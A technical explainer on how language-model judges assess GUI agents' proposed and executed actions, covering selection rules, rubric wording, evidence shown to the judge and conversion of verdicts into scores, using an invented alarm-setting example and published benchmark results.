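# Reliability of language models as judges of GUI agent actions

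## How a language model judges an agent's next action

A GUI agent is software that carries out a user's task by tapping, clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical user interface (GUI) on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop. A language model chooses the actions. Because one wrong tap can spoil every later step, many designs add a judge, which is a second model, or a second call to the same model, that assesses the actions. Papers also call the judge a critic, a verifier, an evaluator or a reward model. It is usually a multimodal model, one that reads images as well as text, because most of its evidence is a screenshot. Its verdicts can determine which action the agent executes, whether the agent has to try again and, in some systems, what the agent learns from.

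### The agent loop

A GUI agent works in a cycle. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes the parts that most systems share. The agent assembles a prompt from the user's request, the current screen, the available actions and a record of its earlier steps. The model returns a plan and an action, typically a function call such as a click at given coordinates. The agent executes the call, which may or may not change the interface, and puts the resulting screen into the next prompt. The prompt includes the record because the model retains nothing between prompts. The record also has to fit into the model's context window, so agents summarise or drop older steps.

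Many systems choose an action in two steps. In *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), a planner describes the action in words, such as a click on the blue button, and a separate grounding model then finds the coordinates. The judge compares the planner's proposals before the grounding model runs, so it can approve the right action and the click can still land in the wrong place, such as one row too low.

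### A small example

Take an invented task. A user tells a phone agent to set an alarm for 6:30 on weekdays. A few steps in, the clock app shows its page for a new alarm. The time already reads 6:30. Below it is a row labelled "Repeat" with the value "Once", and at the bottom a "Save" button. The proposer, the model that generates the candidate actions, offers these:

- tap "Repeat", which opens the choice of days
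- tap "Save", which returns to the list of alarms, where a 6:30 alarm now appears, switched on
- wait two seconds for the page to finish loading

Tapping "Repeat" is the right action. Tapping "Save" is plausible but wrong, because it leads to a screen that makes the task look finished when the alarm will ring on only one morning. Waiting has no effect because the page has already loaded. To rank "Repeat" above "Save", the judge has to connect the word "weekdays" in the request with the word "Once" on the screen.

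### Before the action, after it, or at the end

A judge that works before execution either chooses among several candidate actions or blocks a single one. Savarese and colleagues use a judge to choose among candidates. They do this before execution because GUI actions often have irreversible effects, so an agent cannot play out a whole sequence and discard it, as a model can with a draft of a mathematical proof. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a critic that accepts or rejects a single proposed action. After a rejection, the agent proposes again, up to three times, before execution proceeds. The agent in *WorldGUI* (2025) runs a check before each subtask, because the current screen may already make the subtask unnecessary. For example, the whole alarm task would be unnecessary if a weekday alarm for 6:30 already existed.

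After the action is executed, the judge also has a second screenshot. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to click "Order" but hits the neighbouring "Share" button. Without a check, the agent carries on as if it had placed the order. Qian's critic compares the two screenshots and outputs a probability that the action succeeded, an estimate of progress on the task, and an error type such as "wrong target" or "no-op" (nothing happened). *BacktrackAgent* (2025) uses both a fixed rule and a model. The rule compares the two pages and marks the action as ineffective if they are identical; the model then decides whether the action helped the task. On the alarm page, "Save" would pass the rule because the page changed, so the judgment would depend on the model.

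The two moments pose different questions, even about the same action. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses a critic for each: one decides from the current screen and the history whether a proposed action is reasonable, the other decides from two consecutive screenshots whether the action had its expected result. An action can pass one and fail the other. "Tap Repeat" is a reasonable plan even if the tap misses, and a tap on "Save" does exactly what a tap on "Save" should do. (Their agreement with human experts was similar, 88.7% and 90.6% on a sample of 200 steps.)

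Qian recommends checking after the action by default, because that check uses the actual result and doesn't require guessing the next screen. This is a good argument for actions the agent can undo. For a sent message or a payment, a later check comes too late, so the case that Savarese and colleagues make for judging first is stronger. A system can also judge both before and after an action.

The last possibility is to wait until the run is over and judge whether the whole attempt achieved the task. This outcome judgement takes fewer queries than the step-level judgements above. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) query their evaluator once for a verdict on a run and once per action for verdicts on the steps. But a failed run gets only a single zero, which does not show that the trouble began at the "Save" button.

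### The selection rule

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, write out the rule for choosing among candidates. With the history added, it runs as follows. The proposer receives the goal *g*, the history *h* and the current screen *o*, and produces K candidate actions. The judge J gives each candidate aₖ a score, and the agent executes the candidate whose score is highest:

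sₖ = J(g, h, o, aₖ)

k* = argmaxₖ sₖ

Systems differ in what they show the judge and how it evaluates candidates. Tang and colleagues leave out the history and score each candidate separately. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, include earlier actions and recent screenshots, and their judge ranks three candidates side by side. The natural comparison is an agent with no judge, which executes whichever action the proposer puts first.

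Only the order of the scores affects which action the agent takes here. If the judge gives "Repeat" 0.8, "Save" 0.7 and waiting 0.2, the agent taps "Repeat". It would also tap "Repeat" if the scores were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

### Why extra candidates are not enough

The judge can pick only from what the proposer supplied. Had the candidates been "Save", "wait" and "go back", no judge could have rescued the step. The chance of a correct action is a product of two terms:

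P(correct action) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(judge picks a correct one, given that there is one)

The first term, known as pass@K, is the highest accuracy any judge can reach. Tang and colleagues measured it, along with how often the selected action was correct, on 3,000 steps from AndroidControl, a dataset of human demonstrations on Android phones. They counted an action as correct if it matched the reference action, the one in the demonstration. The proposer was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and the judge was a model they had trained for this task. In the table, the last column is the third divided by the second.

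| Candidates per step | At least one is correct | Judge picks a correct one | Share of winnable steps won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 43.8% | 100% |
| up to 2 | 52.8% | 48.9% | 93% |
| up to 3 | 56.1% | 50.1% | 89% |
| 3.6 on average | 60.8% | 52.5% | 86% |

Going from one candidate to three raised the highest accuracy the judge could reach by 12.3 points, and the judge achieved 6.3 points of that gain, about half. Accuracy kept rising with more candidates, but the judge missed the correct action on a growing share of the steps where one was available. On 44% of steps, none of the three candidates matched the demonstrated action. That figure probably overstates how often the proposer failed, since many screens allow more than one good action and a demonstration records only one.

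Training a proposer can leave the judge less room to improve on its first choice. Tang and colleagues also trained a larger proposer, Qwen3-VL-32B, on about 26,000 reference actions. Its first-choice accuracy rose from 61.4% to 65.4%, while its pass@3 slipped from 74.3% to 73.5%. Training made its proposals more alike, reducing the average number of distinct candidates per step from 2.7 to 1.3. The gap between first-choice accuracy and pass@3 shrank from about 13 points to 8, though the judge still added 2.7 points.

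Correct single actions may not add up to finished tasks, and there is little evidence that a judge without special training improves task success. Nguyen and colleagues ran agents on 360 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop applications, with a limit of 50 steps. They compared a proposer acting alone with the same proposer offering three candidate actions to a judge, using the same model in both roles. With the judge, task success for three Qwen models went from 34.5% to 32.5%, from 44.9% to 47.4% and from 65.7% to 65.1%. Repeated runs differed by up to about two points, so these changes are weak evidence of any effect.

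The results changed when the agents received a written tutorial for each task. With a tutorial, the middle model succeeded on 51.7% of tasks without a judge, 57.4% with a judge that also had the tutorial, and 55.4% with a judge that did not. The judge seems to have helped because it had better candidates to choose from, as one would expect from the product above, although the gains for the other two models were smaller.

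Nguyen and colleagues also examined why runs failed in a variant where the judge could inspect real screenshots of what followed each candidate action. The most common cause was misjudging whether the task was already complete. The second most common was the judge passing over a good action from the proposer, often to repeat one that had already failed. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assigned these causes, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

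### What the scores are for

Selecting the highest-scored action is the use of a score least sensitive to scoring errors. A judge that rates every action 0.3 too high still picks the same one. But it also picks an action when every candidate is wrong, because the selection rule includes no option to reject them all.

Blocking an action requires a threshold. Qian sets it at a success probability of 0.5, below which the agent may retry or go back. A score inflated above the threshold lets a wrong tap through, but a judge that is too strict also does harm. In preliminary tests with verdicts on whole runs, Pan and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting a success did more damage than wrongly accepting a failure. After a wrong rejection, the agent repeated a task it had already completed and nearly always failed, while a wrong acceptance only lost it the chance to retry. For a single action with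 permanent effects, a wrong acceptance probably does more damage.

Scores can also serve as a reward for training the proposer to produce more of the actions the judge approves. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) lists reinforcement learning as a use for verdicts on whole runs, along with filtering training data, scoring benchmarks and choosing among complete runs. A judge's error affects more actions when its scores are used for training than when they are used for selection. If the judge wrongly approves tapping "Save" before the repeat setting is set, selection gets one alarm wrong, whereas training may teach the agent to skip the repeat setting in general.

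### Why hand-written checks do not suffice

Ordinary programs can do some of this judging. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, has a test for each task, which might compare an element of a web page with an expected value. A request that a user has just typed has no such test. Pan and colleagues use WebArena's tests as ground truth, but point out that people have to write them by hand, which limits how much of the variety of real software they can cover.

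Comparing an agent's actions with a human demonstration doesn't require the test, but it does require the demonstration, and it penalizes any valid route the demonstrator did not take. The demonstrations are also unreliable. Pan and colleagues annotated some from Android in the Wild, a large collection of phone recordings, and found that about 36% had failed at their task.

Rules that check the effect of an action, such as the page comparison in *BacktrackAgent*, can catch a tap that did nothing but miss one that did the wrong thing. Minitap completed every task in the phone benchmark AndroidWorld with the help of programmed validators, but Qian notes that these cover only the types of action whose outcome a program can verify. A program can confirm that a text field contains the right text, but whether "Save" was premature depends on what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues also describe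 how older GUI automation scripts needed frequent manual repair as layouts and workflows changed.

Before an action is executed, there is no new state for a program to inspect, so the judge has to estimate from the request and the screen where the action will lead. Language models can attempt this even for apps they were not prepared for. Specially trained judges have only part of this advantage. *OS-Themis* (2026) notes that they struggle in unfamiliar domains and that their training data is expensive to collect.

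### Early history

In 2024 Pan and colleagues judged runs on websites and phones with GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, and with a cheaper pairing of an image captioner and a text model. Their evaluator could also sort single steps into those that completed the task, those that made progress and those that contributed nothing. Human annotators agreed with it on 43 of 50 steps. They used the verdicts to trigger retries and to filter training data, both after the agent had acted. During 2025 several groups began using the judge before the agent acted, and *GTA1* had it choose among sampled candidate actions at every step. With OpenAI's o3 model as both planner and judge, sampling eight candidates instead of one raised success on OSWorld from 41.3% to 43.4% under a 50-step limit, and from 43.4% to 45.2% under a 100-step limit, a gain of seven or eight of the benchmark's 369 tasks.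 A smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, gained more. With 32 candidates per step, it did better in 15 steps than it had in 100 steps without a judge.

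## What the judge is shown and told to reward

For each verdict, a program assembles a prompt from text and one or more images. Part of the prompt is evidence about the task and the screen, and most of the rest is the rubric, which defines a good action and the order in which to weigh the considerations. A judge that picks "Save" over "Repeat" on the alarm page may have missed evidence, such as the word "Once", or it may have read the word but followed a rubric that gave it no weight. A sharper screenshot would help only in the first case.

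### The parts of a prompt

*How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full prompts for its judges, which assess actions on Android phones before the agent executes them. The judges use a world model, which predicts the screen that would follow a given action. In the version below, the prediction is a written description of the whole next page. This example keeps the parts of the published prompt in their original order, but its contents are invented for the candidate action "tap Save".

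| Part | Contents for "tap Save" |
|---|---|
| Role | Score one candidate action; do not carry out or propose any |
| Rules | Task progress first, quality of the prediction second, three "hard rules" |
| Goal | Set an alarm for 6:30 on weekdays |
| Action history | Opened the clock app, tapped the plus sign, set the time to 6:30 |
| Candidate action | Click on element 7 |
| Description of the action | Tap "Save" to store the new alarm |
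| Interface elements | 5: time, 6:30. 6: Repeat, Once. 7: Save |
| Predicted next page | A list of alarms with a 6:30 alarm switched on |
| Screenshot | The alarm page before the tap |
| Order of evaluation | Progress at this step, then whether the prediction is trustworthy |
| Answer format | A reason, a verdict of valid or invalid, and a confidence |

The prompt gives the judge's role first because a model that sees a goal, a screenshot and a list of buttons may well answer with the next action instead of a verdict. A related prompt, for a world model that predicts the page as HTML code, confuses the role by describing the candidate as "the action you picked", although the judge didn't pick it. A judge might assess an action more leniently if it is presented as its own choice. The text version leaves out the phrase.

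The history covers what the current screen can't show, such as settings the agent changed on earlier pages or a tap it has already tried twice. Designs differ in how much history they include. Xu's judge gets a single screenshot and the past actions as text. The judges in *GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) get up to five recent screenshots.

The judge needs the candidate action, its description and the list of elements together, because it can't interpret "click on element 7" without looking up element 7. The list also gives the judge the word "Once" as text, so it does not have to read small print in an image. The screenshot adds what the list may lack, such as a dialog covering half the page. The description is the riskiest part, since it can state what somebody hoped the action would do. If it read "Tap Save to store the weekday alarm", the judge would see a false statement right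 beside the action.

### Progress before plausibility

The rules of Xu and colleagues set a primary objective, which is whether the action moves the real task closer to completion. The quality of the prediction is secondary and counts only as supporting evidence. The hard rules then spell this out:

- If the predicted result does not advance the goal, is off-task or adds a detour without clear need, prefer "invalid".
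- If the prediction looks unrealistic or contradictory, lower the confidence, and prefer "invalid" when the doubt makes progress impossible to judge.
- Do not reward an action merely because the predicted page looks detailed or plausible.

The last rule is needed because a world model is trained to produce plausible pages, so its prediction tends to look convincing whichever action it receives. For "Save", it describes a tidy list with the new alarm in it. For "Repeat", it describes a half-finished form with seven unticked days. A judge that responded to how good the page looked would choose "Save". Under these rules, an implausible prediction can count against an action, but a plausible one alone does not count in its favor.

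This removes a bad reason for approving "Save", but the judge still has to connect "weekdays" with "Once" on its own to see why it should reject the action. The rules also favour rejection, and the one about detours is hard to apply because only a judge that knows the right route can tell which detours are necessary. For example, scrolling through a menu to find a setting may look like no progress.

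The sibling prompts handle a bad prediction differently. The HTML prompt does not rank its objectives, and it tells the judge to treat unreasonable elements in the predicted screenshot as a likely sign of failure, so the judge may penalize an action for the world model's mistakes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent is renaming an audio file, and the HTML predictions for all three candidates contain garbled file names. Read literally, the rule would count even a correct text entry as a failure. The text rubric is better in principle because it treats such a prediction as weak evidence.

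The rule about contradictory predictions cannot catch contradictions between candidates, because each call to the judge contains only one prediction. In another of their examples, a dialog blocked the screen and two candidates tapped the same point to close it. The world model predicted that the dialog would stay in one case and vanish in the other, and the judge scored the identical taps −0.8 and 0.9. Neither prediction contradicted itself, so the rule did not apply.

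Xu and colleagues say they varied several factors, including the format of the prediction, the point at which the agent uses it and the number of candidates, but they do not list the rubric's wording among them. Each format had its own judging prompt, so differences in results between formats may be partly due to differences in the rubrics.

### The judge's own answer as a yardstick

Under a simpler rubric, the judge solves the step itself. Xiong and colleagues use such a rubric for the standard judge that they compare with their own system, GUI-PRA. The judge reviews the goal and the screen, decides which action would be best, compares the candidate with that action, and gives a score from 0 to 100. A correct action with correct reasoning should score higher.

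The apparent purpose is to stop the judge from approving a candidate just because it seems plausible on its own. A judge that has already chosen "Repeat" has grounds to reject "Save". However, the candidate is already in the prompt when the judge forms its preference, which weakens this protection.

The comparison can also penalise a good action. Suppose the alarm page still shows 7:00 as well as "Once", and the agent must change both, in either order. If the judge would change the time first, the candidate "tap Repeat" differs from its preferred action but is just as good. A careful judge would notice this, but the instructions don't require it to check. Scoring against a human demonstration has the same flaw, since a good action can differ from the demonstrated one. The comparison can also reward a bad action. If the judge would wrongly tap "Save" itself, then a candidate that taps "Save"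 matches its preferred action perfectly.

Using one model as both proposer and judge, as Xiong and colleagues did, probably makes this worse. The judge is then likely to favour the action the proposer suggests most often, so it tends to select what the agent would have done without a judge. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. On the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, the standard judge changed success from 20.3% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 47.6% to 49.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On Mobile-MiniWoB++, a set of small single-page tasks, the first model fell from 51.1% to 45.7% and the second stayed at 59.8%. Two weaker models, which completed under 7% of the AndroidWorld tasks without a judge, gained 2.6 and 4.3 points. Xiong and colleagues did not test this judge without the step about its own best action, so these results don't isolate that step's effect.

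GUI-PRA's own rubric drops that step and begins with constraints. The judge lists every explicit requirement in the request, such as an order or a quantity, and gives any candidate that violates one at most 3 out of 10. It then considers the quality of the reasoning, progress, efficiency and correct formatting, in that order. The rubric is meant to catch actions that would usually be progress but are wrong for this request. For example, one AndroidWorld task asks the agent to fill in a new contact and not save it. A judge thinking about how people normally create contacts would reward the tap on "Save". On the alarm page, "on weekdays" is a constraint of the same kind.

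A judge can also write down the result it expects instead of the action. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each action in a completed run with a view of what came after it. It divides the run into groups of actions that share a subgoal. For each group, a separate call drafts a reference with a target state, constraints to check and a preferred process. The instructions are not to demand exact imitation when another process reaches the same correct state. For the alarm, the target state would be an active 6:30 alarm that repeats from Monday to Friday, whether the agent changed the time or the days first.

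Shang and colleagues tested the effect of the reference alone on CUARewardBench, a benchmark of desktop runs in which people labelled key good and bad actions. Without the reference, the judge's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 77.9%. The reference mainly helped the judge reject bad actions. Removing it lowered the share of bad actions rejected from 73.9% to 65.2%, while the share of good actions accepted rose slightly, from 87.8% to 89.0%.

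The reference can also be wrong. Of 63 errors that Shang and colleagues examined, 26 came from poor knowledge of the application. In these cases the reference gave a wrong path as the intended one, such as opening the password manager when the task needed the cookie settings. Allowing other routes does not correct this, because the judge still has the wrong end point.

### Whether the action worked and whether it was worth doing

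A single score for an action combines whether the action was a sensible choice with whether it had its expected result. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* assigns these two questions to separate critics. Shang and colleagues ask both in one call after the action is executed and require a separate label for each.

Their judge first writes down three things for every action: the effect the agent intended, the effect the subgoal required and the effect visible in the screenshots. The labels then come from two comparisons:

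execution = intended effect against observed effect

contribution = intended effect against required effect

Execution can be completed, partial, failed or uncertain. Contribution can be a milestone, useful and efficient, useful but inefficient, exploratory, redundant or harmful. The instructions explicitly allow an action to be both completed and harmful, which is the right rating for a premature "Save".

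The judge may answer "Uncertain" only when the screenshots do not show whether a tap registered. When it is unclear whether an action served the subgoal, the judge must still pick one of the six contribution labels, so a reader cannot tell from the label whether it is a guess or a well-founded verdict.

The contribution labels give more credit for searching than the detour rule of Xu and colleagues does. In one run that Shang and colleagues show, an agent looks for Chrome's Do Not Track setting but never turns it on. Opening the privacy section still counts as useful. A click on "Site settings", which is the wrong page, counts as exploratory, and the click on the back arrow counts as useful because it undoes the mistake. The agent's final claim to have finished gets zero. A judge that rates actions before they are executed could reasonably have marked the "Site settings" click as a detour,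 and would have had no later screens with which to correct that rating.

Splitting the label in two is sensible, but its effect on accuracy by itself is unknown. Shang and colleagues removed several parts of their system one at a time, but they never tested a single merged label with the rest of the system unchanged.

### Explanations, finished tasks and loops

Proposers usually attach a reason to each action. Both rubrics of Xiong and colleagues give credit for good reasoning, so two identical taps can receive different scores if one has a better explanation. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues require their judge to treat the proposer's rationale as a hypothesis, never as evidence that something happened. If the judge has not seen an action executed, it may call the action feasible but not verified. Shang and colleagues apply a similar rule after execution. The agent's stated thought alone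 cannot establish that an action succeeded.

The ranking prompt of Nguyen and colleagues names seven criteria:

- feasibility: the target is visible now
- exactness: the action adds no extra steps
- effectiveness: it makes visible progress
- completion: the agent declares the task finished only when it is
- tutorial alignment: the action follows the tutorial, if there is one, unless the screen contradicts it
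- no regression: it does not break or lose anything
- terminal evidence: ending the run requires hard proof

Before ranking the candidates, the judge must work out from the request what counts as success, then apply every relevant criterion to every candidate. Otherwise, it could reject "Repeat" for adding a step without checking whether "Save" leaves the alarm incomplete.

Two further rules deal with specific failures. When any candidate declares the task finished, the judge must begin its answer by listing every requested condition and marking each as met or not met, and it must reject that candidate if any condition is unmet or unknown. When the screen has barely changed since the last step, the judge must reject any candidate that repeats the method and target of one of the last three actions.

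These rules target the failures that Nguyen and colleagues found most often: misjudged completion and repeated failed actions. All the compared methods used the same rules, so the comparison can't show how common these failures would have been without them. Judges evidently still misjudged completion sometimes, even when told to check for it.

A judge told to check only whether the agent achieved the goal can also miss damage done along the way. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) have their judge answer three questions about a whole run on a website: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have caused side effects, and whether it looped without making progress. The answers are independent. An agent that buys the requested product and several others has succeeded but also caused side effects, and one that keeps clicking a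 disabled button has looped even if it later achieves the goal.

For single actions, the "no regression" criterion partly guards against unwanted changes, as does the reference of Shang and colleagues, which records what must remain unchanged. The rules of Xu and colleagues include no such requirement. If tapping a button advanced the alarm task but also deleted an old alarm, the judge would have little basis in their text rubric for penalizing the tap.

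### Two rubrics on the alarm page

The table shows two of these rubrics applied to the original alarm page, where the time already reads 6:30. The progress-first rubric is the text version from Xu and colleagues, used before execution. The two-label rubric is from Shang and colleagues, used after execution.

| Candidate | Progress-first rubric | Two-label rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Tap "Repeat" | Valid: it opens the choice of days, which the goal requires | Completed; useful and efficient |
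| Tap "Save" | Invalid if the judge notices "Once"; otherwise probably valid | Completed; harmful |
| Wait two seconds | Invalid: the page has already loaded | Completed; redundant |

Tapping "Repeat" is not a milestone, because Shang and colleagues reserve that label for the decisive operation and exclude navigation. Ticking the five days would qualify. If the tap on "Repeat" missed, the first label would change to failed, but the second would not change. The progress-first judge could not record the miss, because it gives its verdict before the tap.

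The label for "Save" is debatable, because an agent could save the alarm, reopen it and then set the days. A judge shown those later steps might rate the tap as useful but inefficient. Before execution, the judge has to rate the tap without evidence of whether the agent will reopen the alarm.

Both rubrics depend on the judge detecting the same mismatch. The two-label judge receives a reference that should already list "repeats from Monday to Friday" as a constraint, while the progress-first judge has to identify that constraint on its own.

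### When only the wording changes

Few experiments isolate the effect of the rubric. In the broadest comparison, Shang and colleagues report results on CUARewardBench for the same models under two published prompt templates, OpenCUA-Reflector and SE-WSM. Each cell below gives the percentage of good actions accepted, the percentage of bad actions rejected and the overall percentage accuracy.

| Judge model | OpenCUA-Reflector | SE-WSM |
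|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3 / 61.6 / 77.7 | 64.8 / 86.0 / 74.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.1 / 36.6 / 67.3 | 69.8 / 72.0 / 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-T | 85.2 / 56.1 / 71.4 | 63.2 / 80.5 / 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.0 / 34.8 / 60.1 | 85.2 / 33.5 / 60.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 67.0 / 59.1 / 63.3 | 86.8 / 26.2 / 58.1 |

For the top three models, changing the template affected the kind of error much more than the number of errors. Qwen3-VL-32B-T was equally accurate with both templates, but it accepted many bad actions with one and rejected many good ones with the other, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. The effect also varied by model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's judgments hardly changed, and GUI-Owl-7B became more lenient under the template that made GPT-5 stricter. Because the comparison is between whole templates, it cannot identify which sentence or difference in inputs was responsible.

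Xiong and colleagues come closer to changing only the criteria. A strong language model writes GUI-PRA's general principles by comparing successful and failed runs. One such principle is that a form is ready to submit only after the mandatory fields are filled in. For each decision, the judge retrieves the five most relevant principles. The test replaced only the model that wrote the principles, and it used the mobile part of OS-Critic Bench, where the judge decides whether single steps are valid.

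The standard judge, which was given no principles, reached 63.2% accuracy. Principles from GPT-5.1 raised this to 64.3%, while principles from the smaller GPT-5-mini lowered it to 61.6%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gap to shallow rules. GPT-5-mini often wrote checks such as whether a tap falls inside a visible box, which a tap on "Save" would pass even if the task required checking out. GPT-5.1's principles instead checked whether the chosen control belonged to the checkout process. Even GPT-5.1's principles lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.1% to 67.9%, so an explicit rubric does not guarantee an improvement.

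An ablation of GUI-PRA on AndroidWorld suggests that criteria help more when the judge can look for the evidence they require. GUI-PRA has tools that zoom in on part of the screen, locate an element or list everything visible. With the principles and these tools, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 54.7% of tasks, compared with 51.7% without the principles, 50.0% without the tools and 49.6% with the standard judge. The version without tools probably kept the constraint-first prompt. If so, replacing the rubric based on the judge's own best action and adding principles gained less than half a point. With the tools available, adding the principles gained 3 points, but that is only three or four tasks out of 116, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

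Principles and tools that suit a judge may hurt an agent. When Xiong and colleagues gave them to the acting model instead, its success rate fell from 47.6% to 32.8%.

### When only the evidence changes

Nguyen and colleagues tested the judge with and without a tutorial for the task, keeping the proposer's inputs fixed. When the proposer had no tutorial, giving one to the judge raised success within 50 steps by 7.0 points for their smallest model, 0.5 for the middle one and 2.0 for the strongest. Only the first gain clearly exceeds the variation between repeated runs. When the proposer already had the tutorial, showing it to the judge added 0.1 to 2.0 points.

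The same document helped more when it was given to the proposer instead of the judge, raising success for the three models by 13.2, 8.0 and 5.8 points.

For verdicts on whole runs, Lù and colleagues kept the three questions the same but showed their judge, GPT-4o mini, the final page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), as both or not at all. The judge always saw the agent's actions and reasoning. Precision is the share of the judge's positive answers that human experts agreed with, and recall is the share of the experts' positive answers that the judge agreed with.

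| View of the final page | Success: precision / recall | Loops: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% / 73.9% | 78.1% / 59.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% / 86.1% | 78.6% / 46.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% / 78.3% | 92.3% / 18.5% |
| Both | 62.1% / 81.7% | 92.5% / 16.8% |

The judge's precision on success was at most 4 points lower without a view of the final page than with one, and showing both views was no better than showing one. The judge must therefore have based much of its verdict on the agent's own record of what it did and why, which Nguyen and colleagues tell their judge to distrust.

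The effect on loops was far larger. Adding only a screenshot cut the share of loops the judge found from 59.1% to 18.5%. Loops are visible in the list of actions, not on the last page, and the screenshot may have drawn the judge's attention away from the list. Recall on side effects also fell, from 76.4% to 31.9%. Precision stayed near 7% in every condition, so nearly all of the judge's warnings about side effects were false alarms.

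The amount of surrounding history also affects how accurately a judge rates single actions. Shang and colleagues compared three ways of dividing a desktop run before judging its actions. Accuracy was 73.7% with fixed windows of five screenshots, 75.7% with the whole run as one group, and 81.3% with the run divided by subgoal. With the whole run as one group, the judge accepted 98.4% of the good actions but rejected only 49.7% of the bad ones. Shang and colleagues explain that almost any action looks relevant to a whole task, while irrelevant actions are easier to spot against a specific subgoal. The grouping therefore changes both the evidence the judge sees and the goal it judges each action against.

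## How a verdict becomes a score

The selection rule needs a number for each candidate action, or at least a ranking, but a language model produces text. A program has to convert that text into numbers or a ranking, and the conversion can change which action the agent executes even when the judge's assessment of the candidates stays the same. The table compares five answer formats for a step with three candidates.

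| Format | Judge calls | What the judge writes | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Valid" or "invalid", with a confidence | 3 | A reason, a label and a number | Common |
| A number from 0 to 100 | 3 | Some reasoning and a number | Common |
| A ranking of all candidates | 1 | An analysis and an order | None |
| The probability of one token | 3, or 1 if the token names a candidate | One token | Rare |
| A trained scoring layer | 3 | Nothing | Rare |

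Three calls can take less than three times as long as one, because they don't depend on each other and a server can run them together, processing the shared part of their prompts once. Written reasoning is slower, because a model generates text one token at a time but processes a prompt in parallel.

Proposing the candidates may use more tokens than judging them. In offline tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used about 11,500 tokens to propose one action and 35,000 to propose three. Predicting what would change on the screen and judging the actions from those predictions raised the total to only 37,800. Their AndroidWorld figures suggest the opposite, with 2,200 tokens per task for the agent alone and 48,600 with predictions and a judge. The two sets of figures probably count different things, so neither is a reliable measure of how many tokens a verdict uses.

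### A label with a confidence

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ViMo*, state their conversion rule explicitly. Their judge labels each action valid or invalid and adds a confidence between 0 and 1. The program then computes:

score = confidence, if the label is "valid"

score = −confidence, if the label is "invalid"

Their prompt defines the confidence as how likely the judgement is to be correct. Under that definition, the probability that the action is good equals the confidence for a valid action and one minus the confidence for an invalid one. Ranking by this probability gives the same order as the signed score, provided every confidence is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the two can disagree:

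| Verdict | Signed score | Probability that the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Valid, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Invalid, 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Invalid, 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

If a judge labels an action invalid and gives that label a 20% chance of being right, it probably means that the action looks wrong but the evidence is thin. On that reading, the signed score is the more sensible of the two, although taken literally the judgment gives the action an 80% chance of being valid. But the signed score places "valid, 0.5" and "invalid, 0.5" a full point apart, even though both mean that the action is equally likely to be valid or invalid.

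Xu and colleagues probably use the same rule, but this is an inference. They report a score of −0.8 for one action, although their prompts allow only confidences from 0 to 1. A minus sign for "invalid" would explain that score. Their HTML prompt also closely follows the one in *ViMo*. The judge's code would show whether they use the rule, but the project page by Xu, Huang and colleagues, *Dataset + Models for Mobile GUI World Modeling*, links only a dataset and models.

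### When a low confidence means "off-task"

The signed score is valid only if the number expresses certainty about the label. Xu and colleagues give their judges a scale for the number, and the number's meaning changes between prompts. The last column is for the prompt in which the world model describes only what changes on the screen.

| Confidence | HTML prompt | Full-text prompt | Changes-only prompt |
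|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Absolute certainty | Near-certain | Near-certain |
| 0.8–0.9 | High confidence | Strongly likely | High confidence |
| 0.6–0.7 | Moderate confidence | Possibly useful | Some progress |
| 0.4–0.5 | Low confidence | Weak signal | Progress doubtful |
| 0.1–0.3 | Very low confidence | Very unlikely or unreliable | Off-task or unreliable |

The HTML scale measures certainty throughout. The changes-only scale measures certainty at the top and progress at the bottom, so a judge that is quite sure an action is off-task could reasonably write 0.9 for its certainty or 0.2 for the lack of progress.

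Suppose the proposer fails to offer "Repeat" on the alarm page, and the judge rejects everything it does offer:

| Candidate | Judge's opinion | Verdict | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll down | Progress doubtful | Invalid, 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Open the "Timer" tab | Off-task | Invalid, 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tap "Cancel" | Certainly wrong | Invalid, 0.9 | −0.9 |

The agent opens the timer because the minus sign reversed the order of the options, even though scrolling was better on the judge's own scale. "Timer" and "Cancel" are both plainly wrong, and their scores differ by 0.7 only because one measures distance from the task and the other measures certainty.

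The reversal does no harm when the judge labels at least one candidate valid, since even "valid, 0.1" scores higher than any invalid verdict. It matters when the judge rejects every candidate, or when the scores are used as training rewards, since the off-task action would then receive the mildest penalty in training. Steps with no good candidate are common when the proposer is weak, as with the small model that Tang and colleagues tested. A simple fix is to drop the label and ask the judge for one number, such as the probability that the action advances the task.

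### Numbers and ties

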